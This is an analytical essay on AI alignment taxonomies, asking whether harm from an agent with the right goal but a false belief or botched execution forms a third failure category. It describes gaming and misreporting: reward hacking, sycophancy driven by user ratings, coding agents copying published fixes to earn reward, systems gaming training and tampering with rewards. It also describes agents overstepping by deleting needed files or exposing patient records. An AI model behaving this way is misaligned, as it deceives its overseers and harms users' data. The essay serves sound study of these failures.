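# Inference-time failure as a third category beside specification and learned-goal errors

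## What are specification errors and learned-goal errors, and what do they leave out?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. When a system does harm that nobody intended, researchers usually look for one of two faults. Either the designers asked for the wrong thing (a specification error), or they asked for the right thing and training produced a system that aims at something else (a learned-goal error). *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, places "most" failures under reward hacking (earning credit through a loophole) or goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal from correct feedback). But a system with a sound specification and the right goal can still do damage if it misjudges its situation or plans badly. It is an open question whether such failures, which arise while a system runs,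 form a third category.

### From intention to action

Suppose an employee asks an office agent, a language model with access to the company's computers, to free disk space, and it deletes files the office needs. Several faults could have caused this. To find the right one, an investigator has to trace the steps from what people wanted to what the agent did.

The process starts with an intention, which exists mostly in people's heads. Here, it is to free up space without losing anything of value. The designers turn it into a specification, which is whatever they use to tell the system what they want, such as a reward function (a rule that turns behavior into a score), human feedback, instructions or tests. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines the term more broadly, to include the training environment and even the training algorithm. The narrower definition keeps specification errors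 separate from learned-goal errors, but under the broader one almost any defect of training counts as a specification error, which leaves little room for a separate idea of a wrongly learned goal.

Developers then train the model by adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage that uses billions or trillions of examples and a refining stage that often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Rewards shape the weights that produce the model's behavior, but nothing in training copies the specification into the model, so the behavior may be directed at the specified outcome or at something that merely accompanied it during training. The learned goal is the outcome the behavior is actually directed at. A model can have a learned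 goal in this sense without having a desire or even an internal representation of the goal.

Inference is the stage when someone uses the trained model, and the model's weights don't change during it. For a chatbot, inference may be a single answer. For an agent, developers add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as a memory, a browser or a command line. The model plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. The office agent lists some folders, concludes that some are temporary, compares a few ways to free up space, picks one and runs a delete command.

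### When the specification is wrong

A specification error, or outer misalignment, is present when the specification rewards or permits behavior the designers do not want. A specification can avoid this error without matching the designers' values exactly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this precise in terms of policies, which are complete rules for acting. Let H(π) be the value of policy π by the designers' own standards, and S(π) the score the specification gives it. If S(π) = a·H(π) + b for every policy, with a greater than zero, S and H can differ without harm because they rank the policies in the same order. The specification is defective when at least one of the policies with the highest S is one the designers would reject. Even then, the system may never carry out that policy, because permissions or other safeguards may prevent it.

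A small mismatch does limited damage if it is small for every policy. Suppose S and H never differ by more than ε, and let s be the policy with the highest S and h the policy with the highest H. Then H(h) ≤ S(h) + ε ≤ S(s) + ε ≤ H(s) + 2ε, so a system that maximizes the specified score loses at most 2ε by the designers' standards. This condition may not hold in practice, because designers check a score against the cases they have thought of, and optimization can find policies outside those cases.

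In one version of the office story, the developers rewarded the agent only for gigabytes freed. This free-space agent may know exactly which folder it is in and what the files are for, but wiping the shared drive still gets the top score.

One documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings are a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what is wanted. OpenAI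 described them as often useful, so the error seems to have been combining the signals in a way that gave too much credit for pleasing people.

### When the system learns another goal

Correct feedback does not fully determine what a system learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. The training score doesn't distinguish between them, so which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the weights' random starting values.

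A learned-goal error occurs when the specification was adequate on the training data, but the system learned another goal that fits the same data. Many researchers call this inner misalignment. Shah and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization, and say it occurs when a model in a new situation still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits some other goal instead of the intended one. They provisionally define a capability as something the model could do well after a little tuning.

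The main example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. For the test, the researchers put in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered competently around the obstacles, but it followed this partner too, repeatedly lost reward, and ended with a far lower score than random movement would have earned. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course. The reward function was correct throughout and never gave reward for following another bot.

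The office agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers did penalize the loss of needed files, but in every training exercise the needed files were recent and the junk was old. The agent would then earn the same score whether it learned to free space without losing anything needed or simply to delete old files. An agent that learned to delete old files (the "old-files agent") passes every exercise, but on its first day in use it deletes a signed contract that is nine years old and still needed.

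Shah and colleagues came across the sphere-following agent "in the wild", but they designed many of their other examples to display the effect, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how often it happens. Three years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems. Newer experiments have extended the idea to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained on questions whose correct answer was in position A learned to choose that position. The experimenters looked for cases in which a model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was the rewarded letter. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly.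 This setup was also deliberate, so it is still unknown how often learned-goal errors occur naturally.

### The agent in the wrong folder

Suppose the office agent now has a sound reward and the right goal. It decides to empty a temporary folder, which is a good decision because nothing in the folder matters. But the command to switch to that folder fails, the agent overlooks the error message, and its delete command runs in the folder that holds this year's accounts. This example is invented, but real agents have deleted users' data.

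The wrong-folder agent fits neither definition. Its reward gave no credit for deleting accounts, and it did not learn deleting them as a goal. It would have left them alone if it had known which folder it was in, whereas the free-space agent and the old-files agent would have deleted needed files even with complete knowledge of the system.

Shah and colleagues exclude some failures from their definition. When they flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They class this as a failure of capability. It also falls under what other researchers call capability robustness, which is whether a system still pursues its own goal effectively in unfamiliar situations. The wrong-folder agent fits this label poorly because it behaves coherently. It plans sensibly from a false premise, and it does such thorough damage because it executes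 the plan well. Sienicki and Sienicki's account accommodates it better. They say a failure must be traced to "specification, learning, execution, or their interaction", and they note that a system may pursue the intended task and still fail under changed conditions.

### Where a failure occurs and where it originates

All three office agents deleted files while running, with their weights fixed, so all three failures occurred at inference time. The same is true of nearly every harm that a deployed system causes, so a category defined by this timing would include almost all of them and would not help explain why they happen. Planning at inference time often just carries out an error that arose earlier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a case in which a model acquires a bad goal in training and inference-time planning lets it pursue that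 goal in situations it has never met. The planning works, so the error is in the learned goal.

The proposed category, inference-time failure, is much narrower. It covers harmful results that originate in search, planning, belief or execution at inference time, even though the specification and the learned goal are both right. One way to find the origin is to change a single link in the chain and check whether the harm goes away. If the wrong-folder agent had the right belief about its location, it would not delete the accounts. Correcting the old-files agent's belief about its location would not save the nine-year-old contract, because that agent would need a different goal.

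The wrong-folder mistake can also be traced to training, since better training would have produced an agent that reads its error messages, but so can every mistake a trained system makes. The definition is based on whether the specification and the goal were right, and by convention it treats missing skill as a separate matter. Anyone who thinks missing skill should count as a training failure, as a wrong goal does, will find this convention arbitrary, and it does need a defense.

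Training and inference are also less separate than the definition suggests. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that chops trees in a small simulated world and never stops learning. As it became good at chopping, it stripped most of its environments bare, then went through a long stretch of near-zero reward before it learned to let the trees grow back. Its weights were changing the whole time, so by the definition it had no inference time. Their other example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers put ten worked dialogues into the prompt, and in each one the model had to ask for two unknown values before computing a sum. Given "6+2", with nothing unknown, the model asked "What's 6?" It had picked up the goal of always asking something first from the prompt, with no change to its weights. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization. That seems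 right, because the fault lies in the goal whenever the model acquired it, but it means that timing alone is not enough to classify a failure.

### Four tests for a category

The value of adding a category of failure depends on whether it has a clear boundary, its cases can be detected, it has its own remedy, and few cases are left unsorted.

The boundary between specification errors and learned-goal errors is not fully clear, because people who know all the facts of a case can still classify it differently. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat an under-specified goal as a specification error, whereas for Shah and colleagues, feedback that fits several goals is what makes goal misgeneralization possible. Single cases can also be hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless,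 gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to a harmful one, which would be a learned-goal error. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was at fault, which would be a specification error. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. It would be unfair to require a third category to have sharper boundaries than these two have.

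All three office agents may leave the same log of the deletion, showing a delete command and an empty folder. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an unexpected action does not prove that a system has acquired a different objective. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would have to rerun the agent under altered conditions, for instance with an old but needed file in plain view, or with the name of the current folder printed before every command. If no such experiment could distinguish them, the third category would be purely theoretical.

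The remedy test is whether classifying a failure correctly changes what people should do about it. It does for specification errors and learned-goal errors. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes coding agents that earned their reward by finding a published fix and copying it. The developers repaired the training environments, using a "hack agent" to search for exploits until it could find no more. Shah and colleagues describe a different problem, in an agent that collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. It had trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and in longer episodes it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. The reward did not need to be changed, because training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

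The wrong remedy can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behavior, but if the ratings are systematically biased, better predictions may only help the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, a more accurate map of the company's drives would correct the wrong-folder agent's error, but it would help the old-files agent pursue its wrong goal by finding more old files.

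A working classification can tolerate some overlap and some unclassified cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, groups risks by the measures that address them and describes its groups as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A third category should still reduce the number of cases that fit nowhere. But if it did so by including every bug, slip and accident that the other two exclude, it would fail the test about boundaries.

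## Where do existing taxonomies put a system with the right goal that still does harm?

Several taxonomies of AI failure cover the wrong-folder agent, although none uses the name inference-time failure. Depending on the taxonomy, the agent lacks capability robustness, makes a mistake, commits an execution error, malfunctions or shows "action misalignment". One of these labels also includes agents that learned the wrong goal, and another may exclude an agent that overlooked the crucial fact in its input.

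### What is left over when the objective is right

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme that breaks alignment into parts. In this scheme, solving the parts is enough to solve alignment, though there may be other ways to solve it.

The scheme depends on two terms, behavioral objective and optimal policy. A system's behavioral objective is what it appears to be optimizing for, judging by what it does. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to a reward function that would explain it. The optimal policy for an objective is the policy that achieves it best, so the optimal policy for a system's behavioral objective is how the system would act if it never made a mistake.

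The implications run in two steps:

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Hubinger calls a system intent aligned if flawless pursuit of its behavioral objective would do nothing that people would judge bad. Intent alignment follows from outer alignment and objective robustness together. A training objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned. A trained system has objective robustness if flawless pursuit of its behavioral objective would be acceptable by the standard of the training objective. Real systems are not flawless, so they also need capability robustness, which means performing well on the behavioral objective even in situations unlike training. A system with both intent alignment and capability robustness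 has impact alignment, meaning that it takes no actions people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

Hubinger gives inner alignment a smaller role than most discussions do. He applies the term only to mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for plans using an internal objective, and for those systems it is one way to get objective robustness. Outer and inner alignment together therefore give only intent alignment. If an intent-aligned system does harm, its capability robustness must have failed, and this is the wrong-folder agent's failure. The free-space agent fails on outer alignment and the old-files agent on objective robustness. Paul Christiano's definition of alignment covers only intent, so under it a well-meant mistake would not count as an alignment failure.

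The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy found these definitions confusing and asked for a precise version, at least in a toy model. It is unclear what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be, or how well a system has to perform to count as performing "well", since no system can do well in every conceivable new situation. Kosoy's example is an AI researcher with good intentions who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher seems intent aligned and still causes a catastrophe, but it is hard to say in what sense they lack capability robustness.

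Let G(π) be how well a policy π does by the behavioral objective, and let π\* be the optimal policy. If "performs well" means that G(π) ≥ G(π\*) − ε for some small ε, which is a natural reading, then performing well does not imply impact alignment. An office agent that cleans up correctly 9,999 times and wipes the year's accounts once may have an excellent average, but its employer would still call that one mistake a disaster. The implication holds only if "well" rules out every serious mistake. In that case, capability robustness amounts to the absence of harmful mistakes, and the scheme's third category covers whatever the other two leave out.

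Rohin Shah, who led the work on goal misgeneralization, had a different doubt. Shah expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, and did not expect a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. The office agents make this plausible, since a larger and more varied set of training exercises might teach an agent both to read error messages and to keep old contracts. But a shared remedy does not make the two faults the same, and Shah's later definition of goal misgeneralization depends on a similar divide between capabilities and goals.

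### Judging by behavior, by causes or by goals

The wrong-folder agent's category also depends on what kind of evidence a scheme uses. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) sets out three ways to draw the distinction, plus a refinement numbered 1.5.

The simplest framing uses only behavior. Developers train a policy until it earns high reward, then put it in a different environment without training it further. If it behaves incompetently there, Ngo calls this a capability generalization failure and keeps it apart from misalignment. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer misalignment when the original reward function would give that behavior a high reward, and inner misalignment when it would give a low one. Ngo puts reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward, in a separate category. A tampering system can receive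 a high reward for behavior that the intact reward function would score very low, so neither label fits.

This framing sorts the free-space agent (high reward) and the old-files agent (low reward) as expected. But the wrong-folder agent's reward for deleting the accounts would also be low, and it deleted them efficiently. Someone who saw only that run could easily conclude that it was inner misaligned, like the old-files agent.

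The classification depends on what "competent" means. As one reader of Ngo's post commented, it cannot mean "earning high reward", because inner-misaligned policies are competent and earn little, and it cannot mean "desirable" either. Another reader suggested that behavior looks competent when it scores highly on some reasonable reward function that an observer can imagine. The word "reasonable" is needed because any policy is optimal for some reward function. The wrong-folder agent, for example, was optimal for a reward function for "delete whatever is in the current folder". That is an implausible goal for an office agent to have learned, whereas "delete old files" is believable. The classification therefore relies on a prior judgment about which goals are likely, as does Hubinger's behavioral objective, which also has to be inferred from behavior. More runs would help, because if the agent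 leaves the accounts alone whenever the command to change folders succeeds, the implausible goal no longer fits its behavior.

Ngo's refinement classifies misalignment by its main cause, as outer if that was wrong training rewards and inner if it was inductive biases. Since both contribute to everything a policy does, Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehavior. If a few training examples with easily corrected rewards had a large effect, the failure is clearly outer. Ngo accepts that more failures will count as outer as developers learn to reward and penalize more things, including a network's internal activity. But this framing covers only misalignment, not incompetence. Applying it to the wrong-folder agent would mean blaming either rewards or inductive biases, which would leave out the agent's false belief about its location.

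Ngo mostly uses a framing based on goals inside the network, where a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. It is a final goal if the correlation survives when other features are held constant, and an instrumental goal if most of the correlation disappears. A policy is misaligned when its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences. The wrong-folder agent is not misaligned by this test, because it gives a low value to losing the accounts and is wrong only about which folder it is in.

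That is the cleanest separation of goals from beliefs in any of these schemes, but it is hard to apply. Ngo's evidence that networks represent outcomes includes an agent trained on the video game Quake III. Researchers found a neuron in it that became active when the opposing team took the agent's flag, but they did not know how such representations affected the agent's behavior. Under the definition, a policy without such representations has no goals and is neither aligned nor misaligned. Ngo also has no name for harm done by a policy whose final goals are fine.

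The last framing drops the assumption that training ends before deployment. If better feedback during deployment could have changed a policy's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe, Ngo calls the failure online outer misalignment. If the goals resist feedback, the cause may be earlier rewards or a strong inductive bias. Ngo doesn't say whether "in time" means ten updates or a hundred thousand, arguing that it depends on how quickly the system can do irreversible damage. The wrong-folder agent can do such damage with one command, and its goals did not need changing.

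A taxonomy from 2026 divides misalignment much more finely, by the reason it arose, and still has almost no room for this agent. It has five inner kinds:

- Precocious misalignment: a partly trained system acquires its own goal and games the rest of training to protect it.
- Perfect-correlate misalignment: the system learns something that always accompanied the objective in training.
- Gradient misalignment: a bias in the weight updates pushes the system toward something other than the objective.
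- Overfit misalignment: the system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goals do not.
- Underfit misalignment: the system departs from the objective even in situations like those it trained on.

It includes two outer kinds of misalignment. In capabilities-based misalignment, training for skill overrides training for alignment. In volition-based misalignment, some limit on the grading, such as a mistaken or rushed grader, leads training to reward something other than what the developers intended.

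Underfit misalignment is the closest category to inference-time failure, because its definition mentions behavior and not goals. The suggested fixes, a larger model and longer training, are also the obvious ways to make a system more skilled. If the wrong-folder agent overlooked failed commands during training too, it would count as underfit. If it read error messages reliably in training and overlooked one only on an unfamiliar computer, it would fit no category, since overfit misalignment requires the goals to fail. Overfit misalignment can begin while a system is running, for example when a rare feature of its surroundings changes its persona, but it is still a failure of the goal.

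### What the system knew

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead divides risks into four areas, based on who, if anyone, intends the harm and whether the system knows about it. Misuse is when a user deliberately gets a system to do harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is when a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the system did not know it would cause. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, when changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

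The wrong-folder agent may not count as a mistake, though it looks like one, because the paper uses "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. It calls a system misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system does not have to be able to put the factor into words. It would be enough if researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the environment. If a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nothing in its input mentioned the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the reason it did harm was outside the system.

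If the wrong-folder agent's command to change folders fails silently, the agent has no way to know, so the reason is extrinsic and the deletion is a mistake. In the original story, however, an error message appears and the agent overlooks it. The message was in its input, and a probe might find a trace of it in the activations. On a strict reading, the agent could in principle have predicted the harm, which would make it misaligned.

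The paper's own examples suggest the opposite. It classes as a mistake the AI systems that failed to recognize sarcasm and suggested adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on. In that case, too, the decisive evidence was in the text the system had read. The paper also attributes mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information", but only missing information is extrinsic, since capability is a property of the system. One way to reconcile these statements is to classify each failure by the probe's result. If the network registered the error message and the agent deleted the files anyway, the failure is misalignment, and if the message left no usable trace, it is a mistake. Researchers could test this, though it would give different labels to two agents that typed the same commands after seeing the same screen if only one of them had registered the message.

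The paper's account of the sources of misalignment supports calling the agent's error a mistake. It divides intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition, which includes beliefs as well as goals. But it names only two sources of misalignment, specification gaming (exploiting a flawed specification) and goal misgeneralization. Some false beliefs do come from these sources. In one of the paper's scenarios, training rewards a stock-trading system for profits and penalizes it only when it is caught trading on inside information, and the system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. That belief comes from the specification, because the feedback was wrong. The wrong-folder agent's belief about its location comes from neither source.

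Bad planning can also count as a mistake. When an agent splits a large task into nested subproblems, the part that solves one subproblem may lack the goals and constraints that governed the whole task. The part that combines the solutions may lack information about how they were produced, and may use them wrongly. The paper compares this to the Challenger disaster, in which upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough.

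The mistakes area is therefore the nearest match so far to inference-time failure, but a loose one. Because the areas can overlap, a case can fall under both mistakes and misalignment without contradicting the taxonomy. The researchers also examine mistakes only briefly. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, partly because ordinary safety engineering already guards against it.

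### Understanding a task and carrying it out

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, listed three kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. In an execution error, the model understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The agent that used the wrong folder clearly made an execution error.

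However, OpenAI's list includes a very similar example under misaligned goals. A user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files, which OpenAI attributes to misunderstanding the task. A fourth office agent might have learned to do what employees want, but take "free up disk space" to mean that it can delete anything nobody opened this week. Its general goal of serving the employee is right, but it has a false belief about what the employee wants, and the goal it formed for this task when it read the request is wrong. OpenAI's list classifies failures by the goal for the task. It also counts an assistant that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website as pursuing the wrong objective. Anyone who defines inference-time failure as acting on a false belief in pursuit of the right goal therefore has to specify which of the two goals must be right.

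OpenAI has since dropped the distinction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the document had been reorganized around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new list of risks consists of manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and "failures originating with GPT". The last entry now covers both wrong goals and botched execution, which Mowshowitz would have kept separate. Because the new list groups risks by who introduces the problem, it doesn't need to distinguish a model with a bad goal from one that was mistaken about what was on the disk. The merger is therefore weak evidence against a separate category, though it does show that a large developer could manage without one in its main statement of intended behavior.

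*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) counts as misalignment any robot behavior that violates the values of society or of the people affected, even when the user means no harm. It divides misalignment into three types by where the violation appears. Reasoning misalignment is in the plan, as when a robot works out how to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Action misalignment is in the movement, as when a robot rightly plans to pick up a bag of chips but grips it so hard that it crushes them. In reasoning-action misalignment, the robot's reasoning and behavior disagree.

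Hubinger would call the crushed chips a failure of capability robustness, not of intent alignment. Sinha and colleagues call them misalignment, and by their criteria the wrong-folder agent is also misaligned, because its plan was good but its command violated what its employer wanted. Action misalignment fits this case better than reasoning-action misalignment, because the agent did what its reasoning recommended, given where it believed it was. The free-space and old-files agents both fall under reasoning misalignment, since their plans already include deleting needed files. The scheme therefore cannot separate a bad reward from a badly learned goal, but it is useful to someone who reads an agent's plans to catch trouble early. Many taxonomies of agent errors similarly sort failures by the step at which they occur.

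Sinha and colleagues also place some harms done with the right goal outside misalignment, in a separate group for contextual hazards, where safety depends on the wider situation. One example is a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy. The robot might lack information about the allergy, in which case its error would be much like the wrong-folder agent's.

### When the agent is unreliable

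*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the most formal definitions. A scenario s consists of a context, a request and a set of tools, and an agent f responds to it with an action f(s). Loss of control occurs when f(s) falls outside A₊, the set of actions that agree with human ethical norms. This counts as misuse if the scenario is malicious or if someone has deliberately compromised the agent. Otherwise, it is a malfunction if the agent is functionally unreliable and misalignment if the agent is functionally reliable.

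These categories cannot overlap, but only the word "reliable" separates them, and the definitions include no independent test for it. Chen and colleagues explain it mainly through examples. Malfunctions include acting on invented facts, choosing the wrong tool, giving a tool the wrong arguments, and faults outside the model, such as an update that sends a call for one function to another. The wrong-folder agent clearly counts as a malfunction. But Chen and colleagues also count goal misgeneralization as a malfunction, which puts the old-files agent in the same category. The free-space agent, which works reliably and exploits a loophole, is misaligned, and no other scheme here draws the boundary between these agents in the same place.

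The distinction matters for their experiments, in which they put 21 language-model agents into simulated workplaces and looked for misaligned actions. To attribute a harmful action to misalignment, they had to prevent malfunctions, so they gave each agent a memory containing the names and identifiers its tools required and made sure every scenario offered at least one safe course of action. They found that misalignment was common across the models.

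These precautions remove only some kinds of mistake. In one of their examples, an assistant in an overwhelmed hospital proposes to upload patient records to an external service to save time. It may give privacy too little weight, or it may have failed to see that the upload would expose the records. Giving the assistant good tools and a good memory does not show which explanation is right. To find out, the experimenters would have to tell the assistant plainly what the upload would do and see whether it still proposed the upload.

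### Where the three office agents land

The schemes mostly agree that the free-space and old-files agents have a problem with their goals, and disagree most about the wrong-folder agent.

| Scheme | Slot for harm despite the right goal | Criterion for the slot | Free-space agent | Old-files agent | Wrong-folder agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's implications | Failure of capability robustness | Performs badly on its own behavioral objective | Outer misalignment | Failure of objective robustness | Failure of capability robustness |
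| Ngo, by behavior | Capability generalization failure | Incompetent in a new environment | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment | Inner misalignment if the deletion looks competent, otherwise a capability failure |
| Ngo, by internal goals | None named | Final goals match human preferences, but harm follows | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment | Not misaligned |
| The 2026 list of seven kinds | None; underfit misalignment is closest | Departs from the objective even in training | Volition-based misalignment | Perfect-correlate misalignment | Underfit if it slipped in training too, otherwise no place |
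| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Mistakes | Did not know the output would do harm | Misalignment (specification gaming) | Misalignment (goal misgeneralization) | Mistake; misalignment on a strict reading |
| OpenAI, 2025 list | Execution errors | Understands the task but carries it out wrongly | Misaligned goals | Misaligned goals | Execution error |
| OpenAI's 2026 list, as given by Mowshowitz | None separate | The failure starts in the model | Failure originating with GPT | Failure originating with GPT | Failure originating with GPT |
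| Sinha and colleagues | Action misalignment | Sound plan, harmful action | Reasoning misalignment | Reasoning misalignment | Action misalignment |
| Chen and colleagues | Malfunction | Harmless scenario, unreliable agent | Misalignment | Malfunction | Malfunction |

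## Is a well-meant mistake an alignment failure?

The wrong-folder agent is aligned under one common definition of alignment and misaligned under another. The choice of definition matters because researchers who treat such mistakes as failures of skill have often also expected them to be less dangerous than bad goals, and so less urgent to study.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Under the narrow definition in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. That assistant is aligned but can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realize that H would mind it. The assistant might even try to build an aligned AI and mistakenly build an unaligned one.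 More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because alignment in this sense concerns motives.

Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On one reading (*de re*), the assistant is misaligned because it is trying to buy apples, which H does not want. On the other (*de dicto*), the assistant is trying to get whatever H wants, and has guessed wrong about what that is. Christiano intends the second reading, under which the wrong-folder agent is aligned, and so is the office agent that took "free up disk space" as permission to delete anything nobody had opened that week. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask H first, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and could misjudge that too.

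Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and its training objective does not settle the question. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people are not trying to maximize it.

In a broader usage associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, "alignment" means the whole problem of building advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. A well-meant mistake with bad enough results is then an alignment failure. Christiano objected that this definition is so broad that it would make some physics count as alignment research, since knowing which high-energy experiments are dangerous could stop an AI from accidentally causing a catastrophe.

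Christiano later adopted the term "intent alignment" for the narrow idea, and some researchers use "outcome alignment" for the broad one. In these terms, the wrong-folder agent is intent-aligned but not outcome-aligned, which settles the verbal question. It is harder to say whether the most dangerous problems are problems of intent.

### Motivation and competence

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah read the definition as a proposal for dividing up the work. Researchers would first learn to build a system that is trying to do what people want (motivation), and then make it capable enough to succeed (competence). The more familiar division was to define the desired behavior and then optimize for it.

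Shah preferred the new division partly because its errors seemed likely to do less harm. Under strong optimization, a slightly wrong definition can lead to terrible results, whereas a helper with slightly deficient skills will probably cause small problems. A slight fault in motivation might also do little harm if the system still accepts correction. People also show that motivation can exist without a full definition, since one person can sincerely try to help another without being able to write down everything the other values, let alone work out the best way to achieve it.

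Shah acknowledged that the new division was informal and had little research behind it. Many researchers expected any sufficiently intelligent system to behave as if it were maximizing some fixed measure of value, which would bring back the problems of the older division. Shah did not find that argument compelling.

The claim that matters most for a third category is that well-meant mistakes are less urgent. Shah thought that a system trying to do what people want could make mistakes, but was much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Christiano likewise preferred the narrow definition because the broad one included many problems that were "much less urgent" and probably needed different techniques. He later regretted using a definition to set research priorities, but in another comment stood by his judgment about urgency. If that judgment is right, inference-time failures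 could be a distinct category and still deserve much less attention than the other two.

### Helping people in ways that damage them

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, found the division useful but thought it left some urgent problems on the competence side. Dai mainly worried that AI systems might corrupt human values while sincerely trying to help. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and human moral judgment may have the same weakness. Helpful systems could give people power faster than they develop morally, or invent entertainment they cannot resist. A system could also produce, at a user's request, a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. It would still be intent aligned, because it would be trying to do what the user wants.

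Shah replied that a well-motivated system would realize it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how it could recognize such actions before it knew what people valued. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering, and expects space colonization to spread it, might see spending resources on almost anything else as an irreversible loss. Shah thought a rough sense of what people would find crazy might be enough, much as most employees know which decisions need a manager's approval.

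Dai did not think approval was a reliable safeguard, because the person giving it is the one whose judgment is at risk. Merely explaining a strange and persuasive plan might corrupt that judgment. Shah suggested gradually expanding what AI systems do, to give people time to think, and expected the solutions to be mostly social. Dai asked why Shah was not equally optimistic that people could coordinate to delay AI until they had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas society could still set norms for how to use advanced AI. Dai pointed out that the same reasoning might once have led people to expect that humanity would agree not to develop AI at all.

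Shah also explained that the original claim about urgency was not meant to cover these problems, which Shah had considered strategy rather than technical research. This is a substantial concession, because it leaves motivation as the urgent part of a narrower technical problem and does not show that every competence problem can wait.

Christiano's rough estimate started from a chance of more than one in three that AI would become clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", a measure of thinking time instead of calendar time. If that happened, Christiano guessed, misalignment would destroy about 20 percent of the future's value. The expected loss is then about 1/3 × 20 percent, or 6.7 percent, which is roughly 0.3 percent a year. Christiano thought that work on how values change might be a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai put the risks from misalignment and from the corruption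 of values each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived in that time, but argued that even a risk ten times smaller should have a tenth as many researchers. Dai counted about 20 people then working full-time on motivation and none on the corruption of values. Christiano agreed that the ratio should be about ten to one, which would have meant two people working on the corruption of values.

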